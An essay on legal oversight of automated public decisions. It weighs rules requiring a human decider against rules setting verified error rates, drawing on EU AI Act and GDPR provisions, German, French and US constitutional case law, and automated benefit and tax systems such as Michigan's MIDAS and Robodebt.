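# Who decides and what is decided: exchanging human accountability for verified quality in AI oversight

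## Rules about who decides and rules about what is decided

When a welfare office refuses someone an unemployment benefit, two kinds of rule may govern the refusal. One kind sets who must make the decision, such as an appointed official who signs the letter and answers for it if the claimant complains. The other sets how accurate the office's refusals must be. It might allow no more than two wrong refusals in a hundred, with an outside examiner checking a random sample of files each year. Laws on the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) contain both kinds of rule. Legislators now face the question of whether they may stop requiring an official and require a low error rate instead, if software makes fewer mistakes than the official did.

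A *decider requirement* is a rule about who must take, approve or answer for a decision. An *output requirement* is a rule about how good decisions must be, and someone other than the decider can check whether they meet it. *Substitution* means relaxing a decider requirement in return for a stricter output requirement, or the reverse.

The two requirements catch different faults. If the benefits statute contains only a decider requirement, a court checks only whether the right official made the refusal. A refusal issued by software alone is unlawful even if every figure in it is correct, while an official's mistaken refusal satisfies the requirement. Now suppose the statute contains only the ceiling of two errors in a hundred. An office that handles 100,000 claims a year can wrong 2,000 people and still comply. None of them can claim a breach of the law, because an output requirement of this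 sort applies to the decisions as a whole, whereas a decider requirement applies to each one. A legislature can adopt both requirements, but it then has to pay both the officials and the examiners who check them.

Michigan removed the human decider without adding a working check on the output. Its unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody monitored. If no answer came, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price 2023), a law review article on people inside automated decisions, reports that a later audit found 93 percent of these fraud findings wrong. After a class action, the state undertook to involve a person in every finding. The agency's own record suggests that this decider requirement guarantees little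 by itself, since 44 percent of findings were wrong even where a human reviewer (a person who sees a system's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect) had taken part. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so comparing them does not show what the reviewers contributed.

### What the human decider is there to do

Whether an output requirement can replace a human decider depends on why lawmakers wanted a human to decide, which they seldom explain. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, including some that ministries would not publicize, such as saving jobs or showing that something was done about automation. For decisions by public bodies, five purposes matter most.

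Catching errors is the only one of the five that is plainly about output quality. An examiner can compare error rates with and without a reviewer, and if the reviewer does not lower the rate, this reason for having one no longer applies. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to meet this standard. A person can take over when the system fails, spot and override bad outputs, or override bad outputs while leaving the good ones alone, up to the point where human and machine together do better than either would separately. They warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control. The legal scholar Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and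 ADM* (automated decision-making), goes further and reads the empirical studies as consistently finding that human oversight does not improve performance. If so, error-catching is the easiest job to replace with an output requirement. But Goldenfein also criticises the experiments as highly stylised, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily in either direction.

Giving reasons is harder to classify. A claimant needs to know why the office refused a claim to decide whether to accept or contest the refusal, and even when the refusal is correct, the claimant cannot tell without reasons. People also seem to care who gives the reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which perceived legitimacy fell as AI took a larger part in a decision, although where the data came from mattered far more than who or what made the decision. But involving a human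 does not guarantee honest reasons, because a reviewer who explains a refusal without understanding why the software flagged the claim is rationalising after the fact.

Exercising discretion sometimes amounts to catching errors. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the hospital can give a blood transfusion if one is needed. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient will adjust it. Benefit law has a harder case, in which a claimant misses a deadline and the official may excuse the delay for "good cause". Two conscientious officials can disagree about the same excuse, and there may be no *ground truth*, meaning an independent standard for calling either of them right or wrong, in which case an examiner could not count their errors.

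A decision also needs an *accountable party*, the person or organisation that must explain it, put it right and bear the penalty. A human reviewer with the power, information, judgment and time to decide can fairly be held accountable, but the law sometimes holds people accountable who have none of these. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let the helmsmen transfer steering control without noticing. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers. The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an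 impact, protecting the technology and those who built and bought it. A statute can place the blame on the agency or the manufacturer instead of the person who decides, but an error rate alone does not make anyone accountable.

The last job of a human decision-maker is to connect the decision to voters. Crootof and colleagues do not list this job separately, though constitutional lawyers would put it near the top. In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a parliament, the parliament supports a government, and the government appoints officials. An official who signs a refusal of benefits connects that decision to this chain. German constitutional law requires such a connection for any exercise of public power, and software lacks it even with a perfect record.

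Some people object to automated decisions on grounds of dignity. The strong version of this objection holds that only another human being can show a person the respect that a serious decision calls for, so no automated system could be accurate enough to replace a human decider. Since this is not a claim about outcomes, no experiment could settle it. The weaker version holds that people are owed attention to their circumstances and a chance to answer back, and that a human decider is merely the usual way of providing these. This leaves room for an automated system that provides them instead.

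### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Political scientists have terms that seem to fit this problem. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, traces them to Fritz Scharpf, who separated two sources of a government's claim to obedience. *Input legitimacy* comes from participation, meaning that voters directly or indirectly gave power to those who hold it. *Output legitimacy* comes from solving problems. Scholars developed the second idea for the European Union, whose institutions are only partly and indirectly linked to voters but could point to results such as the common market. Vivien Schmidt later added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on how openly and fairly a government makes and applies its rules.

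Decider requirements and output requirements can each have input legitimacy or output legitimacy. When the law reserves a prescription to a licensed physician, it sets a decider requirement, but no voter chose the physician. The licence is evidence of competence, and legislators required it because they expected better prescriptions, so the rule is justified by its outputs. An output requirement can also have input legitimacy. If an elected parliament writes an error ceiling into a statute, that ceiling carries the voters' authority.

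"Output" also means different things in the two vocabularies. Scharpf uses it for whether a government deals with problems such as unemployment or pollution. An output requirement sets a standard for particular decisions, and a welfare office could meet it by applying an ungenerous statute without error and without reducing poverty. Throughput rules, such as a duty to hear claimants before refusing them, are a third kind. They concern neither who decides nor whether the result is accurate, and legislators can apply them to an official or a machine.

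The distinction is still useful because it raises the question of which source of legitimacy people want. Engel and two co-authors studied this in a laboratory. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which went to one of ten listed organisations. By default, a random draw determined the recipient. Participants could pay to switch to a regime in which their votes counted: in one the winner took everything, in another the three most popular organisations shared the money, and in a third each organisation's share grew with its votes. The more influence a regime gave participants, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that other people would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to direct the money where they wanted, rather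 than for the sake of participating.

If that holds more widely, people may defend rules about who decides because they expect better results from them, and might give up those rules for a credible promise of the results. That is a lot to infer from students dividing up donations. Choosing where a common fund goes is also quite different from having an office reject your own claim.

### The European rules and their dates

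European Union law contains both kinds of requirement. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its main burdens on "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to judge who is entitled to benefits. Article 14 of the Act sets the requirement about who decides. Companies that supply a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it.

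None of this requires a human to make each decision. Article 14 comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The output requirement is in the next article, the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must state what that level is. The article gives no number and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Suppliers must meet both articles. Human oversight is aimed in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so even a very accurate system needs overseers.

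Neither article binds anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this part of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the Commission limit specific requirements of the Act where product-safety law already protects people equally well.

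Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older rule that has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Whether the right applies depends largely on whether the decision was solely automated, and the program's accuracy makes no difference.

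Goldenfein distinguishes laws that call for a human "final decision-maker" from laws that call for a human "system operator". Of the two European provisions, Article 22 seems to fit the first group because it concerns the person who decides a case, and Article 14 seems to fit the second because it concerns the person who watches a machine.

Article 22 may yet change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, described one of them as weakening the article, but noted that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped that amendment. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported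 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

Outside the EU, politicians have recently called for decider requirements in very broad terms. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office added that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed compact would include both kinds of requirement, with human oversight as well as independent checks.

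Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month. According to the Chinese government's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. It remains unclear what the controlling human would have to do and which of the five jobs the politicians had in mind.

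### A proof that needs no author

In mathematics, a rule about the output can completely replace a rule about who decides. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend from the values of s where the sum converges to all complex numbers except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's model Claude.

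The proof ran to 17 million lines. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it, and would understand very little. But Alpöge had released it in Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. After that, it makes no difference whether Alpöge or Claude found a given step, or whether anybody trusts Anthropic.

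Four conditions make this possible, and a legislator who wanted to exchange the welfare official for an error rate would need all of them.

Verifying quality requires an agreed standard. Mathematicians had agreed on what would count as a proof of the hypothesis long before anyone had one. Benefit law has a comparable standard for deciding whether a claimant's income was below the limit, but not for deciding whether the claimant had "good cause".

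The check has to be practical to carry out. A computer can recheck every line of the proof for anyone who asks. Properly re-examining a benefit file takes about as much work as deciding it did, so examiners check samples, which provide much less information than a complete check. If an examiner draws 1,000 files at random out of 100,000 and finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 1 and 3 percent. At that rate, between 1,000 and 3,000 people have received a wrong decision, but the examiner can identify only the 20 found in the sample.

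The checker must be independent of whoever produced the result. Anyone with a large enough computer can run Lean on the proof without asking Anthropic's permission. But a welfare agency holds its own files, so an outside examiner needs a legal right to see them. Someone other than the agency must also pay the examiner. Article 15 of the AI Act does not ensure this independence by itself, because the supplier provides the accuracy figure in the instructions.

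There also has to be a remedy for errors. If the kernel had rejected a step, mathematicians would have set the proof aside and waited for a better one, and nobody would have lost income they needed. A wrongly refused claimant needs the money soon, from an accountable party with a duty to pay it. Michigan eventually reversed some 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to an August 2017 Associated Press report that Crootof and colleagues cite. The refunds averaged less than $500 a case, and the claimants had stood accused of fraud in the meantime.

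## What constitutional courts allow to be exchanged

A constitution might not allow parliament to exchange the welfare official for a verified error rate. Constitutional courts have seldom ruled on software, but they have often ruled on boards, committees and agencies that took public decisions without the usual connection to voters. Germany's constitutional court has an especially detailed doctrine on how far that connection may weaken and what has to make up for it.

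### From the voters to the official's desk

Under Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, "all state authority emanates from the people," who exercise it in elections and votes and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Article 79(3) forbids amendments to the principles of Article 20, so parliament could not change the constitution to make good results, rather than the people, the source of authority.

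The court's doctrine applies to every official act that has the character of a decision. Legal scholar Florian Becker's 2003 article *The Principle of Democracy* explains that this includes internal steps that prepare a binding decision. A risk score that a welfare office calculates before an official signs a refusal could therefore need a connection to the voters, even if the claimant never sees the score. "The people" means all citizens together, so an agency's staff, or the businesses that depend on it, cannot authorise its decisions in the citizens' place.

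The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 30. Juli 2019* (2019), its judgment on European banking supervision, again describes the connection between citizens and officials. This connection runs through the chain of elections and appointments, the statutes the administration must apply, parliament's influence on the government's policy, and the government's power to instruct the administration. The court sorts these into two strands.

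*Personal legitimation* comes from appointments. Officials have it in full if the people or parliament elected them, or if someone who already had it appointed them or agreed to their appointment. In a simplified case, citizens elect a parliament, the parliament elects a chancellor, the chancellor chooses a minister, the minister appoints the head of an office, and the head of the office hires the official who refuses a claim. If an outsider makes one of these appointments, the chain breaks at that point.

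*Substantive legitimation* comes from control over what the official decides. A statute sets out when a claimant gets the money, superiors check how the official applies it, and the minister can issue instructions and must answer to parliament for the outcome. Becker explains that both strands are needed because every public decision has two components, the person who takes it and the legal power that person uses.

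The combined strength of the two strands is the *level of legitimation*, which must be sufficient for the power in question. The Bundesverfassungsgericht holds that effectiveness matters here rather than form, and that the strands count only in combination, but it has no formula for adding them up. Becker gives an example of how one strand can make up for the other. When many officials stand between parliament and the person who decides, parliament has only weak influence through the chain of appointments, but a detailed statute can compensate by leaving that person little discretion.

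Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a law professor who sat on the court until 1996 and did much to shape the doctrine, held that each strand can partly compensate for the other but cannot replace it. Becker agrees. Somebody has to apply even the most detailed statute to a claimant, and parliament needs a minister it can question about how that person applied it. A properly appointed official with no statute to follow would be just as far from what voters had chosen.

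This theory gives little weight to whether decisions are right. In *Kontexte der Demokratie*, a lecture on divided government, the Zurich constitutional lawyer Andreas Kley calls it a sharpened form of input legitimation, because it considers only how authority was handed down and recognises only the federal parliament, the Bundestag, as able to hand it down. He traces the idea to the monarchies of the nineteenth century, in which a dynasty passed a God-given title from one generation to the next. An heir's title did not depend on governing well. This origin does not refute the theory, and voters may have good reasons, which princes lacked, to insist on a chain of authority. But the origin helps explain why the theory pays so little attention to the quality of decisions.

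### Staff councils in Schleswig-Holstein, 1995

In 1990 the state of Schleswig-Holstein passed a law that gave public employees a strong say in how their agencies were run. When an agency and its staff council could not agree on a measure, the dispute went to a conciliation board, which took no instructions from the government. The board could overrule the agency, even though not all of its members held their seats through the chain of appointments. In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the law went too far (BVerfGE 93, 37).

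For bodies with mixed membership, they required a *double majority*. Members with full personal legitimation must form a majority both of the body and of those who vote for the decision. On a board of five officials from the chain and four staff representatives, a motion carried by three officials and two staff representatives meets the requirement. If two officials and three staff representatives carry it, the vote is still five to four, but the decision lacks sufficient legitimation.

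Kley complains that the rule leads to formalistic recounting of votes. Becker also sees a gap in it, because it covers the decisions a body takes but not those it blocks. If one of the five officials sides with the four staff representatives, they can defeat a motion that the other four officials want.

The court also set two limits on what employees may help decide. They may share in internal decisions only as far as their interests as employees justify it. An official within the chain must also have ultimate responsibility for anything that matters to the agency's public task. Within these limits, how much employees may share in a decision varies on a sliding scale, which Becker sets out in three steps. The illustrations in the table are not the court's.

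| Kind of measure | Illustration | How far employees may share in it |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions, typically with no effect on the public task | Running the staff canteen | Very far: the statute alone can supply the legitimation if an official in the chain is able to intervene |
| Working conditions that also affect the public task | Software that records how fast staff process claims | An official in the chain must be able to take the final decision |
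| The public task itself, with unavoidable effects on employees | Moving officials from one benefit office to another | Employees may only give advice |

Decisions about running the canteen come closest to a full substitution, since nobody with personal legitimation has to make them, though an official must be able to step in. The court accepts this because citizens outside the agency will hardly notice the result. They would certainly notice a refusal of benefits, so under the court's scale an official would keep control of that decision, however good the alternative. The court did not ask whether conciliation boards made better or worse decisions than agency heads.

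### The Emscher and Lippe water boards, 2002

Seven years later, the court was more permissive. Two public water boards, the Emschergenossenschaft and the Lippeverband, manage water along the rivers Emscher and Lippe in North Rhine-Westphalia. The state, local municipalities and private companies have to belong to them, including companies that make the boards' work harder. An assembly of these members elects the people who run the boards, so the chain of appointments from parliament does not reach those people. A 1990 reform also gave employees a third of the seats on the supervisory councils and boards of directors. The Federal Administrative Court, which considered water supply a matter for direct state control, referred the law to the constitutional court.

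In BVerfGE 107, 59 the constitutional court upheld it. According to the headnotes (available in Chinese on a Taiwanese judicial site as the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *「利珀水利會」裁定*, 2002), the strict demand for an unbroken personal chain applies only to direct state administration and municipal self-government. Elsewhere, Article 20(2) allows other forms of organisation. Parliament may set up self-governing bodies for particular public tasks, give the people affected an effective say, and draw on expertise from outside the administration. The court required that a parliamentary statute define the body's tasks and powers precisely enough, and that officials with personal legitimation supervise it.

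One of the court's reasons comes close to an argument from results. According to Becker, the court reasoned that parliament's will has no effect until somebody carries it out, so anything that helps carry it out more efficiently also serves democracy. The state legislature expected employees on the boards to pass on their knowledge, share responsibility and keep industrial peace. A ministry could argue in the same way for software that applies a benefits statute with fewer mistakes than its officials make. The precedent would give the ministry only limited support, because efficiency was an additional reason in favour of boards that already had a statute and supervisors. The court also left it to the legislature to assess whether the boards worked better with employees on them, and did not require evidence that they did.

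Becker thinks the court got the case wrong. Neither the members of a water board nor its employees are the people, so their votes cannot legitimate the use of state power. In his view, the court mixed up the two strands by treating parliament's creation of the boards by statute as if it also legitimated the individuals on them. He also thinks the court contradicted itself by stressing how much the employees contributed and then playing down their influence. If the aim was to use their knowledge, the boards could have set up a way for them to share it without giving them votes. He adds that the court abandoned its own scale of 1995, under which employees could not have taken part in decisions well beyond their working conditions.

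Becker would have accepted the water boards themselves on narrower grounds. The framers of the Basic Law knew of self-governing bodies, mentioned them in the text and gave no sign of wanting to abolish them. Staff representation on such boards came later and needs a separate constitutional justification, such as the principle of the welfare state or employees' own rights, neither of which would justify letting staff help decide how other people may use their land. His objection has some force for automation. If courts may declare the democratic principle "open" whenever an arrangement looks useful, the requirement of a personal chain protects citizens only until someone proposes a useful alternative. The framers knew of neither staff representation on such boards nor automated decision-making in 1949, so on his approach giving a decision to a machine would be no easier to justify than giving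 it to staff representatives.

### The European banking union, 2019

The banking union was a harder case for the court because it involved real power over an important part of the economy. Ulrich Häde, who represented the federal government in the case, notes that it rested on an old idea, that banks operating across Europe should not have only national supervisors. From 2013 the European Union gave supervisory powers to the European Central Bank (ECB). By the beginning of 2019 the ECB directly supervised only 119 of some 3,600 banks in the participating countries, but these held about 82 percent of the euro area's bank assets. Neither governments nor EU institutions may give the ECB instructions. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, which had worked under the finance ministry, also became independent when carrying out tasks under the new system.

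Independence of this kind causes "drops in influence", in the words of the Federal Constitutional Court's English press release, *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union does not* (2019). A minister who cannot instruct a supervisor cannot fully answer for it, and voters who dislike the supervisor's decisions have nobody to vote out. In its judgment, BVerfGE 151, 202, the court found the ECB's independence in this field worrying but still acceptable. It applies two easily confused tests to any lowering of the level of legitimation.

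The lowering needs a justification, and good results do count here. The judges had long accepted the ECB's independence in monetary policy because experience in Germany and academic research suggested that an independent central bank protects the value of money better than politicians who need short-term approval. For banking supervision, they cited more effective work and protection from political pressure and industry interference. But some matters are so politically important that a government may not give up responsibility for them, and the court decides case by case which ones.

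Compensation is a separate requirement, and the court's list of what can provide it has little to do with results:

- Judicial review. Banks can take the ECB's decisions to an internal review board and to the EU's courts. German courts can examine BaFin's decisions in full, on the facts as well as the law.
- Duties to report and answer. The ECB sends annual reports to the EU institutions and to national parliaments. It must answer written questions from the Bundestag, which can also invite the head of its supervisory board to a discussion.
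- What remains of the two strands. Governments still take part in appointing the people in charge, and EU and national law still binds them. The Federal President appoints BaFin's directors on the government's proposal.
- Parliamentary control over the legal basis. Legislators must be able to change or repeal the rules that made the body independent.

The closest thing to an output requirement is the European Court of Auditors' power to examine how efficiently the ECB manages its supervision. Nobody has to show that the ECB judges banks correctly, and it does not lose its powers if it misjudges them. The constitutional court acknowledged that reports and hearings do not fully make up for the lost influence. They allow politicians to see what the supervisor is doing, take it to court and, if necessary, change the system.

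At a minimum, a parliament must be able to take responsibility before the voters for what an independent body does, which requires enough information to judge the body and enough power to change its legal basis. The Bundesverfassungsgericht added that the Bundestag could no longer bear this responsibility if the ECB were free to ignore the Bundestag's questions. The third headnote still describes independent EU agencies as "precarious" from a democratic point of view, even with all these safeguards.

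The court therefore accepts an expected improvement in quality as a reason for parliament to loosen its control, but requires other forms of control in exchange. Kley doubts that the court chooses these on much principle. He lists earlier cases, including one on a film-funding agency whose personal legitimation was insufficient, in which the judges accepted a surrogate because the chain of legitimation would otherwise have ruled out a particular form of administration. He finds it unclear how they select the surrogates, and he thinks the chain itself has become a superfluous piece of theory. In the banking judgment, the court does explain why it requires each form of control, but a legislator planning something new would still struggle to predict how much control would be enough to compensate.

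### Following the law and getting the answer right

None of these cases involved a machine, so they apply to AI only by analogy. One could argue that if a detailed statute can compensate for a long chain of appointments, a program that applied the statute to the letter might compensate for having no official at the end of the chain.

This works best where people have written the program's rules. Suppose a statute refuses a benefit to anyone with a monthly income above 1,500 euros, and a programmer turns that sentence into code. Each decision then follows a rule that parliament passed. If the minister discovers that the code wrongly counts tax refunds as income, a single instruction will correct the error for every future claimant, which is more control than most ministers have over thousands of officials.

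A learning system derives its rules from past cases, so it can reproduce past decisions accurately without following the law parliament enacted. Suppose an office trains one on ten years of decisions, and an examiner finds that it agrees with experienced officials in 99 files out of 100. If those officials misread the statute, the system has learned their misreading, and the examiner cannot detect this from the agreement rate. If parliament raises the income limit on 1 January, officials must apply the new limit from that day, but the system will keep applying the old one until somebody retrains or replaces it.

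A better examiner would compare the results with the current statute instead of with past decisions. That removes both faults, and where the statute gives one right answer, a low error rate shows that most results are lawful, but not that the system applied the law. A program might infer undeclared income from a claimant's postcode and be right 98 times in 100. But Parliament made income the condition, and the two claimants it wrongly flags lose their benefit because of where they live.

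Officials make mistakes too, even those with flawless personal legitimation. The statute binds them because others can enforce it. A superior can correct a mistaken refusal, a court can annul it, and parliament can ask the minister why the office keeps making the same mistake. An error rate does not enforce the statute by itself, but a German court could consider it as evidence. If the effectiveness of legitimation counts for more than its form, an office that gets a third of its cases wrong can hardly claim that the statute controls its decisions.

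It is less clear where a learning system would fit among the people and bodies that the doctrine already covers. German administrative lawyers usually attribute an automated decision to the authority that runs the program, because people there settled its rules in advance. On this view, the program is a tool, like a printed tax table, and the personal strand leads to whoever put it into service. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act fits this view because it allows fully automated decisions only where the law provides for them and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. The comparison with a tax table is weaker for a learning system, because nobody settled the particular rule that decided the case.

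One could instead compare the system with the employees on the 1995 conciliation board, because it influences a public decision and no appointment connects it to the voters. An official in the chain would then have to make the final decision on anything that affected claimants. A human reviewer who approved every output would formally meet this requirement. But if the official lacks the time or knowledge to disagree, the approval should add little legitimation, because the court measures the level of legitimation by its effect.

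How much good results could add to democratic legitimation depends on what counts as a source of it, which German scholars dispute. Brandl-Michel (2021), in *Maßstäbe demokratischer Legitimation*, divides them into monists and pluralists. Monists hold that legitimation comes only from the people and passes only through the institutions the constitution creates, by appointing officials and binding the content of their decisions. An accurate system therefore gains no legitimation from its accuracy alone. Pluralists also accept fair procedures and output legitimation, which comes from good results, so a record of good decisions could count alongside other sources. The study finds no agreement after several decades of debate, though it identifies a growing number of intermediate positions and some acceptance of alternative forms of legitimation. It describes the court's later case law as a period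 of pluralisation in which the doctrine also became more marginal.

Even a pluralist court would probably ask for what the ECB had to provide, including the grounds for a decision, which are difficult to obtain from a learning system. German courts normally review an authority's decision in full, on both the facts and the law. To do this, a judge needs to know the grounds for the decision, and a figure for the system's overall accuracy does not provide them.

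### France: no official at first, but one on appeal

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled on a data protection statute that allowed authorities to make individual decisions solely on the basis of an algorithm. The senators who challenged the statute argued that an authority would give up its power to assess individual situations. They also warned that self-learning algorithms could revise their own rules, so the authority would not know which rules it had applied.

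The Council upheld the provision because of what it took the algorithm to be doing. The statute let an authority use software to assess a person's situation according to rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. It did not permit decisions without a legal basis or under any rules other than the law in force. This resembles the German idea of substantive legitimation, though the Council did not use that vocabulary. It then relied on several safeguards:

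- The authority must tell people that an algorithm produced the decision and, if they ask, explain the main features of how it works. If it cannot do so without revealing a secret that the law protects, it may not rely on that algorithm alone.
- People can appeal to the administration, which may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it decides the appeal. They can also go to court, and the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
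- The software may not use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.
- The authority must understand the processing, and any changes in it, well enough to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how it worked in their case.

The Council concluded from the duty to explain that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation may not be the sole basis of a decision. The wording seems to allow a system that engineers train once and the authority then checks and freezes, provided somebody can still explain it. It rules out a system that keeps learning without the authority's oversight, and probably one that nobody understands.

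France thus gave up having an official take the initial decision in exchange for explanations and a human appeal. These conditions govern procedure and set no standard of accuracy. A simple formula that wrongly refused one claimant in ten could meet all of them, while a far more accurate system would fail if the authority could not explain it. A human also decides only if the claimant appeals, which is a weak safeguard for people who do not understand the letter or never see it, as happened with the unread questionnaires in Michigan.

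### The United States: an officer who may review

The US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) is an unusually pure example of a decider requirement. The Constitution's Appointments Clause distinguishes principal officers, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, from inferior officers, whom Congress may let the head of a department appoint. The secretary of commerce appointed the more than 200 administrative patent judges at the US Patent and Trademark Office as inferior officers. In panels of at least three, these judges could cancel patents the office had already granted. The office's director, a principal officer, could not review their decisions.

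One panel of judges cancelled claims in a patent that the company Arthrex held on a surgical device. Arthrex argued that the judges had no constitutional authority to do so, and five justices agreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that only a properly appointed principal officer could make the executive branch's final decision in such a case. He quoted James Madison on the "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers to the president and from the president to the community. The German chain is nearly the same, but it runs through a parliament instead of a president.

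The government had replied that the director already influenced the judges in other ways, such as issuing guidance and choosing who sat on a panel. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought this supervision was enough to make the judges inferior officers. Roberts thought it made matters worse, because a director could steer the outcome without taking responsibility for it. The parties would then get neither an impartial ruling by experts nor a decision openly made by a politically accountable person.

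The Court's reasoning did not depend on whether the panel had judged the patent correctly. Congress had patent judges chosen for their legal knowledge and scientific ability, but even a long record of sound rulings would not have cured the defect. The remedy did not depend on quality either. The Court removed the bar on review by the director and sent the case back so that the acting director could decide whether to rehear it. It added that the director need not review every decision, as long as he has the discretion to do so.

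*Arthrex* suggests that the Appointments Clause requires much less actual involvement from a confirmed officer than the opinion's language about accountability might imply. A power that the director never uses satisfies the rule, whereas the German court would ask whether the control had any effect. An American agency might conclude that it could let software decide thousands of cases if a confirmed officer had the power to reopen any of them. *Arthrex* does not go that far, since the deciders in that case were people who lawfully held a lesser office.

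Arthrex's later history illustrates the same point. The director's post was vacant when the case came back, so the request for a rehearing went to Drew Hirshfeld, the commissioner for patents, who was performing the director's duties. The president had not nominated him as director, and the Senate had not confirmed him. He refused the rehearing, and in 2022 the federal appeals court for patent cases held that he was entitled to do so while the post was empty. The court also upheld the panel's ruling on the patent, so Arthrex lost its patent claims even though it had won its argument about who must decide.

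## Tax and benefit decisions without an official: Germany and Australia

German tax offices send out many income tax assessments that no official has read. Offices in the state of Thuringia sent more than 230,000 of them in 2025, according to the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*. Australia's Department of Human Services also handed much of an official's work to software between 2015 and 2019, when it told hundreds of thousands of people that they had been overpaid benefits and had to repay the difference. That scheme, known as Robodebt, ended in a court defeat and a royal commission. Both governments had relaxed the requirement for a human decider in routine calculations of income, but only the German parliament had set out in a statute the safeguards that would replace the official.

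### Where German law lets software decide

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows full automation only if the law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Ludwigs and Velling note in a study of automated decisions that these conditions have applied since 1 January 2017.

An agency cannot decide on its own to automate its decisions, because someone with the power to make law must first authorize automation in each field. For Germany's broadcasting fee, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcasters issue fee notices automatically and repeats the rule that decisions involving discretion cannot be automated.

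An authority has *discretion* when the facts are settled and the statute still leaves it a choice. For example, a tax office may waive a debt if collecting it would be unfair in the individual case, and no program may make that decision alone. A *margin of judgment*, which is rarer, exists where courts leave the authority the last word on whether a legal condition is met, as they do with an examiner's grade. A vague word in a statute does not create such a margin, because German courts normally decide for themselves what the word means and whether the facts fit it. Whether a program may decide a case alone therefore depends on these legal categories, not on how hard the case is, and a program could lawfully decide some hard questions. But the law assumes that every case a program may decide has one right answer, so a judge can find the program's decision wrong.

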